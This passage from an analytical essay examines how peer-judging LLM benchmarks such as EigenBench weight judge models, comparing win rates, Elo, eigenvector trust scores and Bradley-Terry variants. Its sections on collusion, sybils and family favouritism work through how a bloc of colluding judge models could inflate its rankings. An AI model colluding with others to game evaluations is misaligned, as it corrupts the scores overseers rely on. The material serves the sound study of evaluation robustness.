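Standardising subtracts a judge's average mark and divides by the standard deviation of its marks. This is a form of reweighting because it reduces the influence of judges who spread their marks widely. It kept the top five in order and moved no model by more than two places. The disagreement with Elo doesn't show that pairwise verdicts lead to a different ranking, because the final Elo ratings mostly reflect whichever comparisons came last. Sequential Elo updates two ratings after each comparison, here by up to 32 points. When models are closely matched, a comparison loses half its influence on a model's rating after that model's next 15 or so comparisons, and each model took part in about 42,000. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise this instability and replace the step-by-step updates with a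 maximum-likelihood fit.

Agreement was weaker on open-ended questions. One of the paper's authors marked 540 of the answers by hand, and these marks had a correlation of 0.520 with the peer marks. That correlation is for single answers, which are harder to assess than a model's average, and it depends on one person's opinion.

The study closest to kindness gives little support to weighting the judges' votes. In *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked 20 models to respond to 100 interpersonal dilemmas, expanded from short scenarios in an existing test, EmoBench. In one of those scenarios, Sarah learns that other children are bullying her younger brother, who begs her not to tell their parents. All 20 models then judged the responses in pairs, with equal votes. The researchers also had 102 people judge responses from nine of the models, and the council's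 ranking matched the human ranking better than any single model's did.

They found that success at the task correlated only weakly with several measures of judging quality. These include consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the order of the two responses is swapped, and separability, the share of pairs of models that a judge's verdicts can tell apart with confidence. In their published results for the 20 models, the rank correlation with the task score is −0.06 for separability and −0.26 for consistency. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Neither measure captures accuracy, since a judge can be consistently wrong. But there is no sign that models that write better advice also judge it better.

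Gemini 1.5 Pro came last of the 20, probably because its responses averaged 115 words when the suggested limit was 250. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote responses twice as long and came fourth. If judges were weighted in proportion to their scores, Gemini 1.0 Pro's verdicts would count more than four times as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro was the better judge on both measures, with a consistency of 52.3% against 34.8% and a separability of 60.0% against 30.5%.

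The gain from a panel also depends on how one counts the verdicts. The council could separate 90.5% of the pairs when each judge's verdict was counted individually, but only 73.7% when a majority vote settled each comparison. Mistral Large alone also separated 73.7%, and the average judge separated 53.3%. Counting verdicts individually assumes that 20 verdicts on the same two responses are independent evidence, so the 90.5% is probably too high.

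### When weighting helps and when it hurts

Suppose that the judges differ only in how often they guess. Judge i gives the verdict of an ideal judge with probability q_i and tosses a coin otherwise. If r_j is candidate j's win rate under the ideal judge, its win rate under judge i is

q_i r_j + (1 − q_i)/2

When judges guess, every win rate moves towards 50%, but the candidates stay in the same order. This also holds for any weighted average over the judges, as long as at least one judge with nonzero weight doesn't always guess. With enough verdicts, weighting therefore spreads the win rates out without changing the ranking, as happened in PRD's main test.

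With few verdicts, random error can change the order of the candidates, and weighting the judges reduces that error slightly. If all judges cast equally many verdicts and the candidates are close, the best weights are proportional to q_i. Using them reduces random error as much as collecting 1 + V² times as many verdicts. Even if EigenBench's trust scores were the ideal weights, using them would be equivalent to collecting 1.4% more verdicts in the GPQA run and 5% more in the kindness run. Collecting those extra verdicts would give the same benefit without assuming anything about who judges well.

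Weighting matters more when judges make systematic mistakes. Suppose several weak models prefer long answers regardless of content, while the strong ones don't. Collecting more verdicts won't remove this bias from the equal-weight average, but giving the weak models less weight will reduce its effect. If the equal-weight average overrates a candidate, weighting helps when it lowers the candidate's score by less than twice the error. A larger drop would leave the score further from its proper value than before.

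So weighting should help most on tasks where answering and judging depend on the same knowledge, the weak judges share a bias, and the scores are unequal enough to make D substantial. It hurts when high-scoring judges share a mistake that lower-scoring ones don't make, such as taking flattery for kindness. It can also hurt when scores depend on something unrelated to judgment, such as answer length in the council's test. When all the judges share a bias, weighting doesn't correct it, because every average of their rows contains it.

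The size of the shift between win rates and eigenvector scores shows how much the weighting affects the results. Judging whether the shift is an improvement requires outside evidence, such as a sample of human verdicts or questions with known answers.

### What the win rate keeps in its favour

If model B has a win rate of 60%, a judge picked at random from the panel will prefer B's answer to a randomly chosen opponent's 60% of the time, counting ties as half. This rate depends on the opponents and judges, and if some pairs of models are compared more often than others, fitted strengths are needed instead. Adding a model doesn't change the existing models' win rates against one another, but it can change their trust scores, even relative to one another, because the new model takes weight from the other judges.

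Error bars are also easier to calculate for win rates. B won 72 of 120 comparisons in the three-model example, so if the verdicts are independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or 4.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 51% to 69%. A's 55% has an interval from 46% to 64%, so B's lead is far from certain. Verdicts on the same question usually aren't independent, so evaluators can resample whole questions, as Margalit and colleagues do. They can do the same for trust scores, but they have to refit the rows and recompute the eigenvector for each new sample. Neither method gives a secure ranking in this example, since changing four of the 180 verdicts can reverse A and B under both.

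Anyone can check a win rate by counting, because each verdict changes B's win rate by 1/120, whoever cast it. A verdict's effect on a trust score depends on the judge's weight, and the verdict also changes the weights of other judges, so explaining one model's score involves everyone's verdicts. Publishing the code helps. LMArena's *Arena Rank*, for example, announces the release of the package that computes the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Breaking the score down by judge, as in the table for the three-model example, helps more because it shows whose extra weight raised or lowered each candidate's score.

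EigenBench could add such a comparison at no cost, since the first step of its power iteration already computes the equal-weight average.

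## When judges favour one another

Chang and colleagues credit the idea behind EigenBench to *Eigenmorality* (2014), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. As a student in 1997, Aaronson had wondered what else the mathematics of web search could define. His post proposed that a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition is circular, as is that of a trust score, and an eigenvector resolves both in the same way. But Aaronson scores people by how they treat high scorers, whereas EigenBench scores a model by how high scorers judge its answers.

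Tyler Singer-Clark, a student of Aaronson's, tried the idea on programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other. The scores mostly fitted intuition, with the program that never cooperated in last place. But Aaronson also describes a society where the method goes badly wrong, in which 98% of the players are always nice to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature, and the 2% respond in kind. The eigenvector rates the majority almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil.

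The majority wins because of its size. With 100 players, if we count each player as cooperating with itself, the cooperation table splits into a block of 98 players with eigenvalue 98 and a block of two with eigenvalue 2. The principal eigenvector belongs to the larger block, so the two players in the smaller block score zero.

Row normalisation removes this advantage. If each of the 100 players divides one unit of trust within their own group, both blocks have an eigenvalue of 1, and power iteration from equal weights gives everyone the same score. But even a little trust between the groups breaks this equality. If each group gives 1% of its trust to the other, the flows balance only when each group holds half of the total, so each outcast scores 49 times as much as a member of the majority.

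Neither calculation accounts for which group deserves its reputation. Luca Trevisan, another computer scientist, pointed out in the comments that eigenmorality can't distinguish a crime syndicate, hated for its crimes, from an equally large ethnic minority, hated for being different. Aaronson agreed, and suggested recording who turned on whom first and what they knew at the time. A trust matrix records neither, so EigenBench has the same weakness.

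Aaronson also imagined using trust networks to identify experts for political decisions, and expected some people to build a separate group of sources that vouch for one another. He replied that anyone could inspect the network and see how few links connected that group to the rest. He worried more about incentives. Before search engines began counting links, people linked to web pages for their own reasons, but a trust network that exists only to produce a ranking invites manipulation. EigenBench's verdicts exist only to produce a ranking, so a developer who cared about the result would have a motive to influence them.

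### How much a bloc can gain

A bloc is a group of judges who favour one another's answers, by agreement or through shared taste. Suppose that the remaining judges, the outsiders, are honest and give the bloc a share e of their trust, while the bloc gives the outsiders a share d of its own. If x is the bloc's combined trust score, then

x = (1 − x)e + x(1 − d)

and therefore

x = e / (e + d)

With equal weights, a bloc that makes up a share f of the judges would get f(1 − d) + (1 − f)e instead. Power iteration starts the bloc at a weight of f, and the first step gives it this equal-weight average. If e + d is below 1, every later step moves the bloc's score further in the same direction, towards e/(e + d). The eigenvector therefore gives the bloc more than equal weights do exactly when e/(e + d) is greater than f.

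Suppose two of ten models form a bloc. The outsiders give the bloc 10% of their trust, half of what an average pair would get, and the bloc gives the outsiders only 5% of its own. The bloc's combined score starts at 20%, rises to 27% after one step and 33% after two, and ends at 67%. On the Elo-style scale, the two models would be rated about 1709 and the average outsider 1348, even though the honest judges consider the two below average.

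Damping reduces the bloc's score from 67% to 31% if 15% of each model's trust goes to trusted outsiders, just as EigenTrust directs some trust to pre-trusted peers. Spreading the same 15% equally over all ten models reduces the score only to 41%, partly because the bloc receives some of that trust.

The bloc can keep 95% of its trust with EigenBench's best-of-all rows if its judges prefer each member's answers to each outsider's about 99% of the time, which is extreme but possible. It can't keep that much with rows made from shares of wins, because an outsider wins every contest between two outsiders. Ten models form 45 pairs, and the bloc's two models can win at most 17 of those contests, 16 against outsiders and one between themselves. The bloc can therefore give itself no more than 17/45 of its trust, or 38%.

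| Rows | Trust the bloc keeps | Bloc's score, equal weights | Bloc's score, eigenvector | Eigenvector with 15% damping to trusted outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all | 95% | 27% | 67% | 31% |
| Win shares | 38% | 16% | 14% | 11% |

The eigenvector makes the bloc's advantage much larger with best-of-all rows and slightly smaller with win shares. The judges' favouritism is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the rows are built.

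The comparison keeps e at 10% throughout, which is a simplification because sharper rows also reduce the trust that honest judges give to weak candidates. If the outsiders' verdicts imply an e of 10% under win shares, they imply about 6.5% under best-of-all rows without ties. The bloc would then get 57% from the eigenvector and 24% from equal weights, so the conclusion still holds.

Win shares don't always work against a bloc, either. By the condition above, the eigenvector favours the bloc whenever e exceeds fd/(1 − f). For two models among ten, this threshold is 15.6% with win shares, so a bloc that honest judges consider average, and give 20%, still gains a little from the weighting. With best-of-all rows and d = 0.05, the threshold is 1.25%, so the eigenvector works against the bloc only if honest judges consider it almost worthless.

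### EigenBench's collusion test

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when some judges collude. They started with three honest personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist) and added as many as five others told to favour one another's answers. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew, but the honest personas' scores hardly changed, even when the colluders were in the majority.

Chang and colleagues rescaled the honest scores to the honest group's own average, so the stability of those scores doesn't show that the group kept its share of the total trust. Suppose the three honest personas hold trust in the proportions 6 to 5 to 4. Their rescaled ratings are 1532, 1500 and 1461 whether they hold 90% of all the trust or 9%. If honest judges trusted all eight personas equally while the five colluders kept 95% of their trust within their own group, the honest three would end up with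 7% of the total, and the rescaled scores would not show it.

The rescaled scores are evidence that the colluders didn't change how the three honest personas compare with one another. This may not be hard to achieve, since all the personas apparently ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 Mini, and the colluders probably rated the honest answers much as the honest judges did.

The test may also understate what determined colluders could do, because the colluders in it did not always follow their instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt the colluders "would indeed dominate the Elo ranking once they become a majority". Levine is more confident in the talk, where a slide is headed "EigenTrust resists coordinated gaming" and the reason given is that the method reduces the weight of models that disagree with the consensus. But five colluders among eight judges can form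 the consensus, and the method then reduces the weight of the honest judges. In the two-group model, even a small minority can gain weight if it keeps enough of its trust within the group. To support the claim of resistance, Chang and colleagues would need to report the honest group's share of total trust as colluders join, alongside its share under equal weights.

### Fake identities

One participant can form a bloc alone by entering under several names. Security researchers call the extra identities sybils, and they call a reputation system sybilproof if nobody can improve their rank by creating them. Jonathan Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if relabelling the participants doesn't change anyone's reputation. The basic result comes from *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005). *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost,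 2026) summarises it as showing that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, but some asymmetric ones are.

Suppose an attacker copies the whole network, creating a fake participant for every real one and the same pattern of ratings among the fakes. A symmetric method cannot tell the two halves apart, so it gives the fake copy of the top participant the same score as the original. To prevent this, a method has to treat some participants differently from the start, for example by designating a few as trusted.

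Without human judges, EigenBench is symmetric because its scores depend only on the trust matrix and it starts from equal weights. EigenTrust is asymmetric because it has pre-trusted peers, but asymmetry alone doesn't make a method sybilproof. Prost classes EigenTrust as limiting what fake identities can gain, but not as sybilproof.

Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strict, because a system fails it if an attacker can gain even one place in the ranking. They ask how much an attacker can gain. In PageRank, a page can often multiply its score by three or four by exchanging links with one partner and linking to nothing else. The partner returns everything it receives, except the 15% lost to random jumps at each step. The page's score is then 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, times what it receives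 from elsewhere.

Their alternative is to score a participant by the probability that a random walk reaches it before the first jump. A participant's verdicts on others can't affect this probability, because they influence the walk only after it has reached the participant. In the ten-model example, a walk that starts from trusted outsiders reaches the bloc before the first jump with probability 0.36, however the bloc divides its own trust. The probability would rise to 0.53 if the outsiders gave the bloc 20% of their trust instead of 10%.

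Participants can still use their verdicts to help or harm others, within limits. Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that changing their own links never lets participants overtake anyone with at least twice their reputation. Fake identities help only if random jumps can land on them, so they are useless when all jumps lead to a fixed set of trusted participants.

More recent designs limit the influence of fake identities in other ways. In *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for markets in which AI agents trade, a seller's reputation depends on which buyer is asking. A new seller's score can't exceed the total value of the business that the buyer has already settled with sellers it knows, however many fake customers vouch for the new seller. But all sellers who reach this limit get the same score, so the buyer can't rank them. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) recommends giving less weight to participants'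 ratings of one another, which has much the same effect as stronger damping.

Prost proposes counting only the weakest of several reputation signals, so that inflating one of them achieves nothing. In simulations, collusion rings and networks of fake identities lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But the ranking of honest accounts also matched their quality less closely.

Unlike an open network, a benchmark has an operator who decides who takes part, so nobody can add a thousand fake judges to EigenBench without the operator's consent. But the operator can create a similar problem by accident.

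### Several versions of one developer's model

EigenBench's run with 37 models included six from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and four from Alibaba's Qwen family. Models from one developer may share training data, style and standards for judging answers, so these groups could act as blocs even though nobody planned them that way.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour models from their own family, using 9,312 verdicts and four families of open models from 2024. No judge assessed its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma) more support than judges from the other families gave the same answers.

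Their method also applies to a trust matrix. Reading down a column compares different judges of the same candidate, which removes the effect of the candidate's quality. By this measure, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Reading along a row instead compares the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives others. By that measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, with a preference of 16 points, and Yi looked unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's were the worst.

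Familiarity may explain part of the judges' preference for text from their own family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, as text from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Other studies mostly find that judges favour their own family, but not always. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a larger effect in medicine, where judges ranked eight answers and placed their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. One of those two answers was usually the judge's own, so the effect may mostly come from judges favouring their own answers. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated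 their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but one judge was 1.2 points more generous to all models. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found slight favouritism in Gemma and Llama judges, while the Qwen judge was harder on its own family than the others were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect.

A preference of about 7 percentage points would have little effect on trust scores. Suppose all 37 models were equally good and only the six from OpenAI favoured one another, each winning 57% of its contests with outsiders when another of the six was judging. Their combined score would rise from 16.2% to 16.9%, a gain of about 7 rating points for each model. Other families presumably favour their own as well, which would offset some of this. EigenBench's small test of adding two Claude models gave no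 clear sign of mutual favouritism.

Shared taste is probably a bigger problem than favouritism. If all six OpenAI models prefer long answers, that preference fills six of the 37 rows and benefits any model that writes at length. Awuni and colleagues found that the panel's composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, relative to a panel balanced across families. An operator could deal with this by giving each developer the same total judging weight.

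Excluding judges' verdicts on their own family would deal with favouritism, at least where the operator knows the families. In the ten-model example, the bloc's score would fall to 9% if trust between its members were set to zero. Exclusion doesn't work for blocs that nobody has identified, such as unrelated models that learned the same habits from similar data.

### Giving people part of the trust

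Chang and colleagues' option of giving human judges a share p of every model's trust also limits what a bloc can gain. If people give the bloc a share h of their own trust, its score becomes

x = (1 − p)((1 − x)e + x(1 − d)) + ph

Suppose that people agree with the honest outsiders and also give the bloc 10%. With best-of-all rows, the bloc's score falls as follows:

| Share of trust controlled by people | Bloc's score |
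|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 15% | 36% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% |

Giving humans a small share of the trust provides much of the protection, but even when humans hold half of the trust, the bloc gets noticeably more than people think it deserves. Levine's slides describe EigenBench's trust scores as "grounded by human-judge base case", but the main published rankings come from models alone, as in the first row of the table.

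Human verdicts are also scarce. In EigenBench's comparison of human and model judges, seven people each assessed about 50 scenarios on eight separate criteria, giving roughly 400 verdicts per person. Errors in a person's row affect scores more than a 15% share suggests, because a bloc passes most of the trust it receives back to its own members. In the example, each percentage point of human trust in the bloc adds 0.54 points to its score. If the only human judge shared the bloc's taste and gave it half of their trust, its score would be 58% instead of 36%.

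## Weighting judges by agreement instead of rank

Weighting judges by their own scores is possible only if every judge is also a candidate, and it helps only if good candidates are good judges. Chang and colleagues state the second condition as EigenBench's premise. The methods in two papers from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, require neither condition. They estimate a judge's reliability from how well its verdicts fit a ranking that all the judges produce together, so a judge can receive weight without answering any questions itself.

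### One ranking, sharper and duller judges

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, arrived at nearly the same model. Both add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. Let v_i be the logarithm of candidate i's strength. The probability that judge k prefers i to j is then

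P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (v_i − v_j)))

The positive number γ_k measures how sharply judge k responds to differences in strength. If a judge with γ = 1 prefers one answer to another by odds of 3 to 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it by 9 to 1, and a judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random. If γ = 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Qian and colleagues call their version BT-σ and write the parameter as σ_k = 1/γ_k.

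The likelihood multiplies one factor for every comparison:

L = Π P^y (1 − P)^(1 − y)

Xu and colleagues set y to 1 if the judge prefers i, 0 if it prefers j, and ½ for a tie. Qian and colleagues instead use the probability that the judge model assigns to preferring i, which they read from its output layer and average over both orders of the answers. A judge that is 90% sure therefore contributes more than one that is 55% sure. Their main method needs open-weight models because closed ones don't reveal these probabilities.

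An older method, Crowd-BT (2013), assumes that an unreliable judge sometimes gives a random or reversed verdict, however easy the comparison. With γ, a dull judge makes most of its mistakes on close pairs and can still get the easy ones right, which describes a weak language model more naturally.

This is also the model EigenBench fits, with one dimension (d = 1) and no ties, where γ_k is the judge's lens and v_i is the candidate's disposition. Unlike EigenBench, the agreement-based methods rank the candidates directly by the fitted v.

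### How the fit recognises a good judge

Nobody tells the fit which verdicts are right. It chooses the scores and the γ's together so that the observed verdicts are as probable as possible, and at that point two conditions hold. For every candidate i,

Σ_k γ_k × (actual wins of i under judge k − expected wins) = 0

and for every judge k,

Σ_i v_i × (actual wins of i under judge k − expected wins) = 0

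Under the condition for candidates, a win counts in proportion to the γ of the judge who awarded it. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the candidates by their γ-weighted wins, for the same reason that ordinary Bradley–Terry strengths follow the win rate. The condition for judges fits each γ to that judge's verdicts, so γ is large for a judge that nearly always prefers the candidates with high scores and small for one that favors high and low scorers equally often.

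Suppose a sharp judge and a noisy judge each compare three candidates, X, Y and Z, 100 times per pair. The sharp judge prefers X to Y 57 times, X to Z 90 times and Y to Z 87 times. The noisy judge prefers X to Y 40 times, X to Z 53 times and Y to Z 55 times.

| | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Wins for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp judge | 147 | 130 | 23 |
| Noisy judge | 93 | 115 | 92 |
| Equal weights | 240 | 245 | 115 |
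| Weighted by γ (1 and 0.064) | 153 | 137 | 29 |

With equal weights, Y ranks first. The joint fit gives the noisy judge a γ 0.064 times the sharp judge's, and X ranks first.

The comparisons with Z expose the noisy judge. The fit has to put Z far below X and Y to explain the 90 and 87 wins the sharp judge gave them over Z. The noisy judge split those same pairs 53 to 47 and 55 to 45 despite the large gap, so it must be close to guessing, and its 60 to 40 preference for Y over X carries little weight. X's lead is still uncertain because it rests almost entirely on the sharp judge's 57 to 43 preference for X over Y.

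Only the products γ_k(v_i − v_j) affect the probabilities, so doubling every γ and halving every score leaves them unchanged. Xu and colleagues require the γ's to multiply to one, which fixes the scale, and the scores to sum to zero. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the fit recovers the true scores and γ's if all the judges share one ranking.

### Gains over equal weights

Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ with eight small open models as judges. They used SummEval (100 news articles with 16 summaries each), Topical-Chat (60 conversations with six possible replies each) and NovelEval, which asks how relevant a passage is to a question. These are the rank correlations with human scores, averaged over the aspects that people rated:

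| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Gemma-2-9B as only judge, Bradley–Terry | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

The gain from weighting is the difference between the second and third rows, 0.011 to 0.016. Qian and colleagues attribute the larger step from the first row to the second to the Bradley–Terry model's consistent global ranking. That can't be right if the averages use the same data, because every judge compared every pair, and in that case the Bradley–Terry model ranks candidates exactly as average win probabilities do. More likely, the scores improve because the Bradley–Terry fits average both orders of each pair, which removes much of the position bias, while the formula for the plain average uses only the comparisons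 in which the candidate's answer came first.

Gemma-2-9B alone did almost as well as the weighted panel. On Topical-Chat, it scored 0.637 when Qian and colleagues reduced its probabilities to plain verdicts, higher than any method using all eight judges. As with PiCO, weighting mainly brought a mixed panel close to the performance of its best judge. The NovelEval results are weak evidence because they cover only seven of the 21 questions, those on which the judges' preferences weren't close to random.

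The learned weights track consistency better than accuracy. Across the eight judges, 1/σ_k correlated with how free a judge's verdicts were from cycles at 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. It correlated with how well the judge alone matched human judgments at 0.72 and 0.67.

Xu and colleagues had ten larger models judge Chatbot Arena conversations involving 20 candidates, then compared the results with a ranking from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.970 with equal weights and 0.996 with learned ones. With 20 candidates, 0.996 is equivalent to about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking. One change they emphasise is GPT-4's rise from third place to first, but its weighted score is 0.728 against 0.725 for Claude-v1, and the intervals around these scores are more than a hundred times as wide as that gap.

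Their other evidence is weaker. In a test with six poor judges and two good ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921, but the reference was the weighted method's own ranking from the full data, which gives that method an advantage. The γ's in this test ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so one verdict from Kimi counted as much as 76 from the DeepSeek model.

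On a new data set with 45 candidates and about 36,000 comparisons, weighting left 24 candidates at the same rank and moved the rest by at most four places. The average width of the confidence intervals fell from 0.211 to 0.185, but the weighted scores were also less spread out, so the two widths aren't directly comparable.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues where judges differed in γ, the equal-weight fit's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals kept shrinking around estimates that were slightly off. Equal weights still give the right order in the long run if every pair is compared equally often, as they do when judges differ only in how often they guess, but the estimated distances between candidates are biased.

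One weight per judge seems to be enough on these tasks. Qian and colleagues gained at most about 0.002 by fitting a separate σ for each aspect, such as fluency or relevance. Xu and colleagues let γ vary with question length. Some judges were sharper on long questions and others on short ones, but no candidate moved more than one place in the ranking.

The weights can be unstable. Llama 4 Scout's γ was 5% of Qwen2.5-7B's on MT-Bench, 62% on UltraFeedback, another set of open-ended prompts, and 132% in the test with six poor judges. Xu and colleagues report that γ is largely stable between MT-Bench and UltraFeedback. That is true for most judges, but a weight learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

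### ValueArena's trust scores

ValueArena, the leaderboard built on EigenBench, also uses agreement, but only to rate the judges. It derives the candidates' ratings from fitted strengths. Its methodology page, last updated in April 2026, describes both calculations.

ValueArena first fits one strength per candidate to all the verdicts together, with one shared parameter for ties. It has no lenses for individual judges, so every verdict counts the same. It builds a trust matrix only after this fit, with judges as both rows and columns. The entry for judges i and j is the share of cases in which j agrees with the fitted ordering when i would have disagreed with it. If the ordering is taken as the truth, each judge in effect trusts those who were right where it was wrong. After damping, the resulting scores appear on cards beside the leaderboard.

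These trust scores only weakly separate good judges from bad ones. If three judges agree with the ordering 90%, 80% and 50% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, their trust scores without damping are 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. The third judge's verdicts are random, but it still gets more than a quarter of the trust because random verdicts agree with any ordering half the time. Damping brings the scores even closer together.

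ValueArena lists the down-weighting of unreliable judges as a partial remedy for bias, but its page describes no step that uses the trust scores to calculate the ratings. As described, the leaderboard weights all judges equally and reports on them separately. Equal weighting has the advantage that the ratings don't depend on any assumption about who judges well, but a reader who knows the EigenBench paper could easily mistake the ratings for trust scores.

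ValueArena lists two more limits. If a candidate wins or loses every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. A penalty in the fit keeps the strength finite but doesn't guarantee that the value is right. The traits also overlap. Models that score well on the loving constitution tend to score well on goodness too, so the leaderboards for different traits aren't independent evidence about a model's character.

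### Shared errors and confident outliers

Agreement is a poor guide when most judges make the same mistake. Suppose that X writes longer answers than Y, but Y's are better. Three of five judges favour length and choose X 80% of the time, while two careful judges choose Y 70% of the time. With equal weights, the careful judges' votes still count, and X wins 60% of the comparisons. The best fit puts X ahead and gives the careful judges γ's close to zero, as if they were guessing, so X's weighted win rate rises to 80%.

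Qian and colleagues call this problem a fundamental limit of any method without outside labels, because nothing in the verdicts distinguishes a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that judges err independently once their γ's are taken into account, and leave shared biases to future work. A panel could easily violate that assumption. The EigenBench run with 37 models, for example, included six from OpenAI, which could share biases.

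Qian and colleagues add that BT-σ weights judges by internal consistency rather than agreement with the majority, so it can favour a consistent minority. The likelihood supports this up to a point. If the two careful judges chose Y 95% of the time instead of 70%, the best fit would favour Y and model the other three judges' verdicts as guesses.

The same property makes the method vulnerable to a single overconfident judge. Suppose that ten judges each prefer X to Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, and one prefers Y in 95 of 100. Equal weights put X first, with 605 wins to 495. If X is ranked first and the lone judge is treated as guessing, the verdicts are about e^20 times as probable as they would be if all eleven judges were guessing. If Y is ranked first and the other ten are treated as guessing, the verdicts are about e^49 times as probable, so the best fit puts Y first. It would take 25 judges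 with the 60% preference for X to outweigh the lone judge.

Each of these solutions is a separate peak of the likelihood, as in the one-dimensional EigenBench example with two camps of judges. A search that starts from equal weights may stop at the lower peak, which puts X first. Xu and colleagues' proof that the solution is unique doesn't apply here because it assumes that all judges share one ranking.

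A judge can be decisive for bad reasons. One that always prefers the longer answer will have few cycles and give the same verdict every time. Someone trying to manipulate a ranking could exploit this by making a judge's verdicts as one-sided as possible. Row normalisation in EigenBench prevents a judge from gaining weight through confidence alone.

Shared errors distort rank-based weights too, as in the earlier example of judges who mistake flattery for kindness. Weighting by rank helps only if the careful judges rank highest as candidates despite the bias. It also gives the wrong weights whenever a model's skill at the task doesn't match its skill at judging, a problem that agreement-based weights avoid.

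### Do high-ranked models judge well?

Xu and colleagues publish both a ranking of 45 models as candidates and the γ's of 20 models as judges, though they don't compare the two. Fifteen models clearly appear in both lists. The rank correlation between their scores as candidates and their γ's as judges works out at 0.60 with the γ's from UltraFeedback and 0.52 with those from MT-Bench. Rank is therefore some guide to how sharply a model judges, but there are large exceptions:

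| Model | Rank as candidate (of 45) | γ on MT-Bench | γ on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 1.78 | 1.97 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 1.89 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39 | 0.79 | 0.12 |

If judges were weighted in proportion to their strengths as candidates, GLM-4.5-Air would count about 24% more than Llama 3.3 70B, but by their γ's on UltraFeedback, Llama should count 18 times as much as GLM-4.5-Air. These γ's come from one prompt, which forbade any explanation, and GLM-4.5-Air might judge better if it could reason first. They also measure agreement with the jointly fitted ranking, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading them as a measure of correctness.

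Measuring correctness requires test items with known answers. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made such items by generating pairs of conversations about a document and planting a single flaw in one conversation of each pair. For example, the assistant may contradict something it said earlier or invent an answer that the document doesn't contain. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the turn with the flaw and names the type of flaw from a list of seven. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 652 remained after automatic checks and later filtering.

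Tang and colleagues rate judges and items together with a Bradley–Terry model that treats each judgment as a match between a judge and an item, which the judge wins by getting the item right. An item's strength is its difficulty. When every judge sees every item, this ranks the judges only by how many items they get right. As a cross-check, they also ranked the judges using a random walk between judges and items, similar to PageRank, that takes the items' difficulty into account. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.94. They kept the Bradley–Terry ratings as the main result because these have error margins and still work when judges have seen different items.

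This walk uses an answer key to decide which verdicts count, so unlike the walk behind EigenBench, it doesn't need to assume that good candidates judge well or that the majority is right. However, a model produced the key. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it ranked second among 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

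Tang and colleagues conclude from Opus 4.7's eleventh place that being good at generating text doesn't directly make a model good at judging it. The jump to third makes that case less clear. A comparison within the Claude family supports the conclusion better. Opus 4.7 judged less accurately than both its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how long to think, settled on its verdicts too quickly. If so, ranking the model by its answers to other tasks might never reveal the habit that made it a less accurate judge.
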